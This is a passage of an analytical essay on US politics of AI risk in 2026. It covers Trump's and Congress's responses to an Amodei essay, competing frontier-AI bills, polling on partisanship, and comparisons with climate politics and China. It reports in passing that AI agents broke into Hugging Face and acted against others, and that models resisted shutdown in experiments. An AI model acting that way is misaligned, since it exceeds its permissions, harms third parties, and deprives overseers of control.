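Trump responded from Ireland on 13 September. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and summed up the stakes as "Whoever wins AI wins". He posted about it three times the next evening. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quoted him describing "a sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. He said Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

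Trump used "conspiracy" to refer to both people who objected to data centres and people who feared superintelligence. The two groups overlap, but many opponents of data centres are worried about their electricity bills. A week later he assured the public that robots would not attack anybody soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Amodei, however, had written about software breaking into computers, which had already happened.

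A person can consistently believe that AI will determine which country wins and that warnings about it are a hoax only if they expect AI to be both enormously powerful and reliably obedient. The summer's break-ins were evidence against reliable obedience.

Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI czar, made a more serious argument. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought the frontier was moving too fast, they could slow down on their own without using Washington to slow their competitors. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, similarly told reporters on 15 September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

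This recommendation has two problems. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and the world's most capable model arrives at nearly the same time anyway. The companies also may not be free to slow down together. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He probably meant competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The companies might therefore need Congress's permission to do what Sacks and Johnson recommended.

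Still, Sacks had identified a weakness in Amodei's position. Amodei thought that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet, yet his only unilateral step in September was to let evaluators into Anthropic's building. He partly addressed the objection in November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Johnson also cited competition with China, rejecting a moratorium because the United States would "lose our edge". Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, though some Democrats had. Johnson thought warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, but he admitted that Congress did not yet understand the problem well enough to write rules. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit with Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the companies.

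### Democrats without a common plan

Democratic leaders agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do about it. "Warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have," said Chuck Schumer, who demanded a classified briefing for every senator, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, promised to make AI a priority, and Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to do so.

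The strictest proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, announced in early September, before Amodei's essay. Sanders's office said the bill would outlaw systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". A company that tried to build one would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve it, and its leaders could go to prison for up to 20 years. A federal committee would enforce the ban at home while the government sought similar bans abroad. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reported that the sponsors cited the summer's hacks and the first synthetic virus designed by AI as reasons for the bill.

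Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should find these penalties mild. But it is hard to tell when a company has broken the law, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and researchers have already seen ordinary models resist shutdown in experiments. A prosecutor would need a test that applies before training, such as a limit on computing power.

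Other Democrats wanted less:

- Ted Lieu of California had a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. If companies could not switch off a rogue system, Lieu said, people might as well go to an island in the South Pacific "and wait for the apocalypse".
- Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.
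- Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews.
- Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a select committee of both parties, with the power to summon witnesses.

A select committee that could compel testimony might have been more useful than another bill, because AI was split among committees on security, energy, jobs and consumer protection. However, legislators often use select committees to avoid making a decision.

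### Republicans who broke ranks

Mike Rogers, an ally of Trump and the Republican candidate for the Senate in closely divided Michigan, had more to lose than most by disagreeing with the president. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He may have been persuaded, or he may have been responding to polls seven weeks before the election, but he judged that a Republican could say this and still win.

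Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk" and promoting his bill with Richard Blumenthal to make testing compulsory. He said the White House was already doing some of this informally and that he would like to "firm it up". Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress, which Johnson had warned against. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but thought that industry should write the first rules. John Kennedy, who in 2023 had asked witnesses to imagine that AI had a "berserk wing", was preparing a kill-switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of these bills had a date for a vote.

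John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was the most powerful of the dissenters and the quietest. He was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Work on bipartisan legislation had begun before the essay. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On 15 September, Thune was no longer sure that his bill would get "any traction".

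Reports also differed on what the senators wanted. Basu described the plan by Thune and Klobuchar as narrow. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The senators had published no text, so readers could not tell whether the two reports described the same bill.

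### Sorted by frame and by party

The table groups the main politicians by how they framed the danger that September, as science fiction, ordinary engineering, national competition or a threat to humanity. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and a few people belong in more than one row.

| Main frame | Republicans | Democrats and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | Trump; Johnson, more mildly | Nobody prominent |
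| Ordinary engineering | Thune, Tillis, Moran | Klobuchar, Van Hollen, Cantwell, Trahan |
| National competition | Trump, Johnson | Schumer, in part |
| Threat to humanity | Hawley, Rogers, Steve Bannon | Sanders, Casar, Lieu |

Politicians' framing of AI risk cut across party lines, and Republicans appear in every row of the table. Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were among the people most afraid of superintelligence, and both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought this was perhaps the strangest sight of the week. Basu still saw the usual party quarrel, with a Republican president against regulation and Democrats in favour of it, and thought agreement on a federal law almost unimaginable before early 2029.

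The two sortings agree in the first row. The two people who dismissed the danger altogether were both Republicans, the president and Speaker Johnson. Their offices matter more than their number, because voters tend to take their views from party leaders and Johnson controlled what the House voted on.

Politicians who framed the risk in the same way did not agree on a remedy either. Hawley and Sanders both spoke of a threat to everyone's existence, but Hawley wanted a testing programme and Sanders wanted prison sentences. Lieu and Moran could sponsor the same bill without agreeing about existential risk. Schumer asked about China's access to advanced chips and the testing of American models in a single request, so his concern about China did not stop him from wanting oversight at home.

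Sacks fits none of the rows, because he was mainly arguing about the companies' motives.

### A "morally binding" promise

Johnson's summit took place at the White House on 29 September but produced no law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", which means that nobody could sue a company for ignoring it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

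Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start", while Sacks seemed to treat the matter as closed, writing that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". The accord suited both men because it mentioned future "laws or regulations" without promising any. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

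Trump had thus endorsed a weak version of Amodei's first step two weeks after calling his warning part of a conspiracy. During President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the third step. The essay was named after its second step, a limit on how fast the companies could go, which the administration left out.

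On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Researchers reserve that term for AI far more capable than any human, but in official usage it now covered even spam filters. The order did not change what Sanders and Casar wanted to ban, since a bill can define its own terms. But it made their cause harder to explain, because a voter who heard that Democrats wanted to ban "super intelligence" might reasonably think they wanted to ban chatbots.

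In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee with the most say over technology, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Democrats were publishing one proposal after another and feared Republicans would push through a weak law in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

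Then Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the bill by Obernolte and Trahan, by then called the FRONTIER Act. He argued that Anthropic's bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The bill is the best evidence for the view that the company's warnings served its business, better than anything Sacks had offered. A company that wants a slowdown but drafts a weak law for it is either very cautious about what Congress will accept or hoping to avoid a stronger law.

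### The midterms and the president's new words

AI was an issue in the elections of 3 November, but it did not divide the candidates neatly. In Michigan, Mallory McMorrow had sought the Democratic nomination for the seat Rogers wanted. She campaigned on an unusually detailed AI programme, on the theory that voters do care about existential risk. The rival political action committees sometimes supported the same candidate. The group that opposed strict regulation and the group that favoured it both planned to spend money on Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican.

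Democrats won control of the Congress that begins in January 2027. The result does not show what voters thought of AI, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were also judging Trump on prices, immigration and the rest of his record.

Trump did not change course. Three days after the vote, Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, described him praising the "riches" that AI would bring, despite growing grassroots opposition. He had also begun to call the technology "superior intelligence". Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, pointed out that people in the technology industry increasingly describe AI as a mind that may be superior to its makers rather than as a tool. Cash was troubled that Trump seemed to think he alone should govern it.

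The wording is odd compared with what Trump said in September, though the president often uses superlatives and Cash may be reading a lot into this one. Brad Sherman had warned Congress for years about machines superior to people. Trump accepted that premise but concluded only that America should own them.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. This was much stronger than what critics had found in the leaked draft six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei asserted without argument that AI will turn out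 well if everyone does their job. He noted that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

### Three bills in December

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

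| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval needed first | Models must meet government standards |
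| Limits on the speed of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, and Dean Ball had said in June that Trump's officials were preparing to build one. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. By then the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Officials serving a president opposed to regulation were therefore already doing some of the work that these bills would give to regulators, but without a law, the next order could end it.

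The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which would close the gap Kasten had noticed. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against others, as OpenAI's agents had against Hugging Face. The regulator could set bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, which Good described in 1965.

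None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim called this a remarkable shift, since only six months before, preemption had been one of the concessions needed to pass a federal law. A less encouraging explanation is that preemption was mainly a Republican demand, and Democrats who expected to control Congress in January had less reason to make concessions for Republican votes. Trahan's revised bill no longer had Obernolte's name on it, although she said they were still talking.

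Trump could still veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a Democratic majority would need the support of many Republicans besides Maloy. Some Republicans were looking for a position they could defend. In December Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, while Trahan told Democrats not to wait for the 2028 presidential election. A poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

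The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary the power to halt a model by emergency order almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it and Trump signed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028. Amodei wrote in his September essay that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet, a period that ends in September 2027.

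## Did the early framing cause the later politicisation?

The early framing of advanced AI gave American politicians many of the arguments they used in 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't explain well why the parties' leaders took the sides they did. Democrats and Republicans had shared these frames for years without splitting, and so had politicians in other countries. The leaders moved apart after Joe Biden regulated AI and Donald Trump promised to undo the regulation.

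Politicians have split over AI much more than the public has. Views in Congress "now largely track party lines", according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, with Democrats mostly wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favouring a hands-off approach. Congress had looked less partisan on AI about three years earlier. Blaming the early framing therefore requires showing how the words officials and experts chose before 2023 pushed leaders apart afterwards. This could have happened in at least four ways, each of which would have left different evidence.

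### A ready-made joke

For decades officials associated superhuman machines with films and novels, so anyone could dismiss a warning by mentioning *Terminator*. If such dismissals caused the party split, one party should have used them much more often than the other, and its voters should have found the warnings harder to believe.

For most of the period, people in both parties treated the risks of advanced AI as a joke. Ralph Hall, who complained in the House in 2003 that some fears belonged in science fiction, was a Democrat at the time and a Republican by the following January. Twenty years later, a Democratic president's press secretary laughed when a Fox News reporter asked whether AI would kill everyone. The prominent scoffers of September 2026 were Republicans, but both parties had joked about the risks for so long that the early joking cannot explain why Republicans did so then and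 Democrats did not.

Conservative voters found the warnings hard to believe, at least until the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to arguments for AI safety rules. The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard. Conservatives then stopped treating catastrophic risk as fearmongering. In the new script, the researchers acknowledged that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. Participants responded by naming films themselves, from *2001* to *Maximum Overdrive*,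 and the comparison with fiction now helped them understand the warning.

The groups were small, and the researchers changed other arguments between the rounds, so this is only a hint that who gave the warning mattered as well as what it said. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue for the American public, but that supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Most people who warned about AI were scientists or Californian executives, so their warnings could have divided listeners by party however they were worded.

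A larger test found that talk of extinction does little to motivate people of any kind. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, against different competitors.

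Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last among most groups of respondents. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six themes. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

One drawback of the method is that some theme must come last even if people find all six persuasive. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they had already argued that extinction was the wrong subject for doing so. But if the result is right, it weakens the case against the early framing in two ways. A warning that moves few people in either party can explain why politicians ignored the subject, but not why they later fought over it. And if people in 2025 responded weakly to talk of extinction,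 a bolder campaign on the same theme in 2016 would probably have struggled too.

### Allies who quarrelled

Many people worried about extinction argued with people worried about present harms, when the two camps might have formed one large coalition for regulating AI. If this quarrel caused the later political conflict, we would expect hearing about extinction to make people care less about present harms, and the two camps to have obstructed each other's laws.

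In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to a reply, *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this complaint step by step, starting with the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI.

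Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for that claim. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the simplest explanation was ChatGPT, which could have increased both the investment and the fear. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group was not neutral, but their point about cause and effect is still a good one.

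Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

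The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

In one contrary result, from May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In June the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about discrimination or fraud.

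The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions, whereas a Senate committee has a fixed number of hearings and must choose their topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The quarrel did obstruct a bill, California's SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill neglected present harms, as this explanation would lead us to expect. But Lofgren was a Democrat, and so were the bill's sponsor and the governor who vetoed it. The quarrel mostly divided people on the left. It may have kept the bill from becoming law, but it should have made the two parties look more alike.

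The quarrel may also have given AI safety a narrower reputation than it deserved. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 research papers and found that many dealt with practical faults in existing systems, such as errors caused by noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh feared that people who reject predictions of extinction would resist safety measures if they thought the whole field was about extinction. That is plausible, and JD Vance's Paris speech fits it, but the review did not measure how politicians react.

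### Influence that looked like a plot

Experts who advised policymakers privately rather than campaigning publicly left themselves open to accusations of plotting. If the October 2023 reports on funded advisers caused the party split, Republican hostility should have risen soon afterwards, and opponents should have attacked the donors more than the rules.

Hostility was slow to appear after the reports. The Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran proposed licences six months later, and Josh Hawley introduced his testing bill nearly two years after the reports. When David Sacks brought up effective altruism, he was already fighting Anthropic over state laws, and he could have accused the company of regulatory capture even if donors had disclosed all their payments.

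The closest study of how AI policy became partisan, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, suggests that quiet expert advice once helped keep the parties from dividing over it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, about 2%. They also examined how legislators in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. Legislators in both parties deferred to academics and other experts whom neither party saw as opponents.

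Supporters of these laws also practised what the researchers call subsystem shopping, choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. For example, someone who wants to regulate algorithms could present it as an insurance pricing issue to avoid an argument about policing and race. Jacobson and colleagues found that this became harder as AI grew into a subject of its own.

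The study covered only bills that became law, which probably makes early AI policy look more cooperative than it was. Those laws also dealt with particular uses of AI, not with superintelligence. Even so, the study is evidence against the view that private advice was bound to end in party conflict. Private advice worked as long as legislators saw the advisers as neutral, but it is harder to see them that way after learning that a donor with a cause is paying them.

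### Caution as disloyalty

When officials described AI as a race with China, they made it easy to accuse anyone who wanted to slow down of helping China win. If this framing contributed to the later politicisation, opponents of safety rules should cite competition with China, and that argument should work better on Republicans than on Democrats.

Both predictions hold up fairly well. Trump called the demand for restrictions a conspiracy that pleased only China, and Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that Republican voters are more likely than Democrats to consider it highly important for the government to grow the economy and compete with countries such as China. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives worried more than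 liberals about China getting American chips, and some conservative men asked what would restrain China if the United States restrained itself.

Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, however. Fear of China can lead to a treaty as easily as to a race. It also led Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn to want strict limits on chip sales. Kamala Harris, a Democrat, promised in 2024 that America would win. The race frame was therefore equally available to both parties, and people could use it to argue for or against rules.

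It is also unclear how much the *early* use of the frame mattered. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Those events could have led politicians to start talking about a race even if they had never read a national AI strategy. Of the four explanations, this one has the best evidence, but much of that evidence is about what politicians said after 2024.

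### What voters said in 2026

If the early frames shaped opinion deeply, Republican and Democratic voters should disagree about the danger itself. Four surveys from 2026 help test this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a poll of 4,531 adults. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump posted about a conspiracy against AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September.

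| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 73% | 80% | 7 |
| Worry that AI will take a job in their household (Reuters) | 47% | 61% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 53% | 77% | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 40% | 4% | 36 |

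The partisan gap among voters is smallest on whether AI safety matters and largest on whether Trump is doing a good job. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties.

While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% had no opinion, so his posts had evidently not persuaded them yet.

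The Annenberg survey shows how much a politician's name can distort the answers. In it, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues covered by the question. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. But in September Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats. The parties may have started to earn different reputations during the year, or the pollsters may have asked different questions.

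The early framing is least able to explain how opinion changed over time, because what officials wrote in 2016 stayed the same while the presidency changed hands. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI worried them more than it excited them, according to Pew Research Center figures in Progressive Review's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, the parties were level. By September 2026, in answer to a different question, Democrats were clearly more worried. Opinions of AI companies moved in the same direction. They were roughly equal in the two parties in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable views of the companies and Republicans' views had improved, according to an Axios and Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

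### Four rival explanations

People often grow more worried about a policy when the other party is in charge of it. On this view, Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause because Biden signed the 2023 order. The timing fits well, since the Republican platform promised to repeal the order less than nine months later. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on testing, which suggests that he minded who had written the rules at least as much as what they required. If Trump had won in 2020 and signed a similar order in 2023, Democrats might have been the ones to complain.

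The parties' old disagreement about regulation could have politicised AI even without Biden's involvement. Republican leaders have usually wanted lighter rules for business. They had little reason to object while AI bills mostly set up committees, but more reason when bills proposed licences, audits and fines. Jacobson and colleagues found this pattern in the states, where agreement on mild measures turned into disputes once legislators proposed stronger ones. The old disagreement would also explain why the parties differ on regulation despite being equally concerned about AI, as the headline of Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* says. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes voters dividing over AI in line with their broader political beliefs.

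This explanation has exceptions, some of them large. Romney and Hawley wanted strict rules, and a small majority of Republicans in the Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little. The Engagious focus groups suggest a reason. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but were more willing to accept particular measures, such as a kill switch or a duty to report incidents. A Republican politician who votes against regulation in general may therefore disagree with voters who would support most of a bill's provisions.

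Industry money could widen that distance. AI companies stood to lose billions from strict rules, and would have lobbied against them even if nobody had mentioned killer robots or China. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that politicians have more freedom to follow interest groups when voters rank an issue low. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024 and complained about Biden's approach to AI, a year before their firm helped launch the political fund Leading the Future.

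Money better explains why leaders ignored voters than why they divided by party. Leading the Future and its main opponent each supported candidates from both parties. If donors alone had determined the parties' positions, both parties might have ended up against regulation.

Public attention might also be enough to create conflict. Few voters cared about AI in 2016, so no party could gain from taking a side. Once people worried about their jobs, their children and their electricity bills, each party had a reason to blame the other, although attention alone would not determine which side each took. Something similar seems to be happening elsewhere. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, finds that parties are starting to give the subject very different political meanings, though not all of these countries shared Washington's early debate.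 But attention also surged in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and American senators still worked across party lines that year.

These causes probably worked together. AI became important enough to fight over, Biden's order and the parties' existing views determined which side each party took, and companies gave both sides more to gain or lose. Politicians took their language from the older frames. A Republican leader who had already decided to oppose safety rules in 2025 could call the risks science fiction, describe the rules as a donors' plot or cite the race with China, and his audience would be familiar with all three arguments.

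### The climate comparison

Climate change is the example that experts worried about AI most wanted to avoid following. It was not always partisan. As a candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Like the 99–1 vote on state AI laws in 2025, this vote looked like unity but was little help in predicting what would happen next.

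In *A Widening Gap* (2008), the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright used Gallup polls to trace the split among voters. In the late 1990s, about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. The scientific evidence then grew stronger, but by 2008 only about four in ten Republicans thought the effects had begun, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

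Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that efforts to inform the public about climate science had only a minor effect on concern about climate change, while the behaviour of political leaders and campaign groups had a much larger one. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) studied decades of news coverage of climate change and concluded that Republican voters were partly reacting against the prominent Democrats, most famously Al Gore, who kept appearing in it.

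This research supports the explanation based on Biden more than the one based on early framing. It also counts against the idea that the AI experts' fatal mistake was staying silent. The climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee in 1988 that global warming had begun, and newspapers put him on their front pages. Climate change became partisan even though climate scientists were candid in public from the start.

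The comparison fails in several respects:

- Unlike oil companies, the leading AI companies announced the danger themselves. Republicans who distrust their executives may discount the warning for that reason.
- Scientists can measure warming every year. Nobody can measure progress towards losing control of AI in the same way, so a single event such as the Hugging Face break-in can change opinion far more than one hot summer.
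- The environment was already a cause that voters associated with Democrats when global warming became well known. Voters had no such habit with AI, and Republicans were for some years the more worried party.
- The climate gap took more than a decade to open, but ChatGPT was only four years old at the end of 2026. AI may look less partisan than climate mainly because it has had less time.

### Other political systems

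According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citizens in very different countries tend to prefer government regulation of AI to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation, although elites' answers differ. If the public wants similar things everywhere, the differences in political conflict must come mainly from leaders and institutions.

British politicians used most of the same early frames as American ones, from jokes about terminators to promises of becoming an AI superpower. Yet when Labour replaced the Conservatives, it kept Sunak's AI institute and changed one word of its name. Similar early framing therefore does not have to lead to a party split. However, neither British party had passed a binding law on frontier models, so they had less to disagree about.

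Chinese officials have talked about competition at least as much as Americans have, but this has not stopped them from warning about loss of control. In 2017 China set out a plan to lead the world in AI. Seven years later, the committee that writes its cybersecurity standards told providers of generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with any system able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify" (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In September 2024 the same committee published a safety framework that mentioned AI systems seeking power and trying to take control from humans. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control.

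In November 2026, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

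The lack of visible conflict in China is weak evidence that better wording prevents politicisation, because no opposition party there can win votes by mocking the *Qiushi* essay or by accusing the government of ignoring it. Officials who disagree do so in private, so the absence of public disagreement reveals little about what they think. The Party's idea of safety also includes the Party's own safety. The 2024 standard that mentions self-replication directs companies to suspend a user who makes three forbidden requests in a row, and lists inciting people to overthrow the socialist system among the main risks of AI-generated content. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such statements were.

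The Chinese case shows only that a government can talk about the risk of losing control of AI while racing to build it. This is harder for American leaders, because a rival party can use their admitting the risk against them.

African governments have different priorities again. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read national AI strategies and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. Every government presented AI as a route to development. Nigeria linked it to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to become the continent's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

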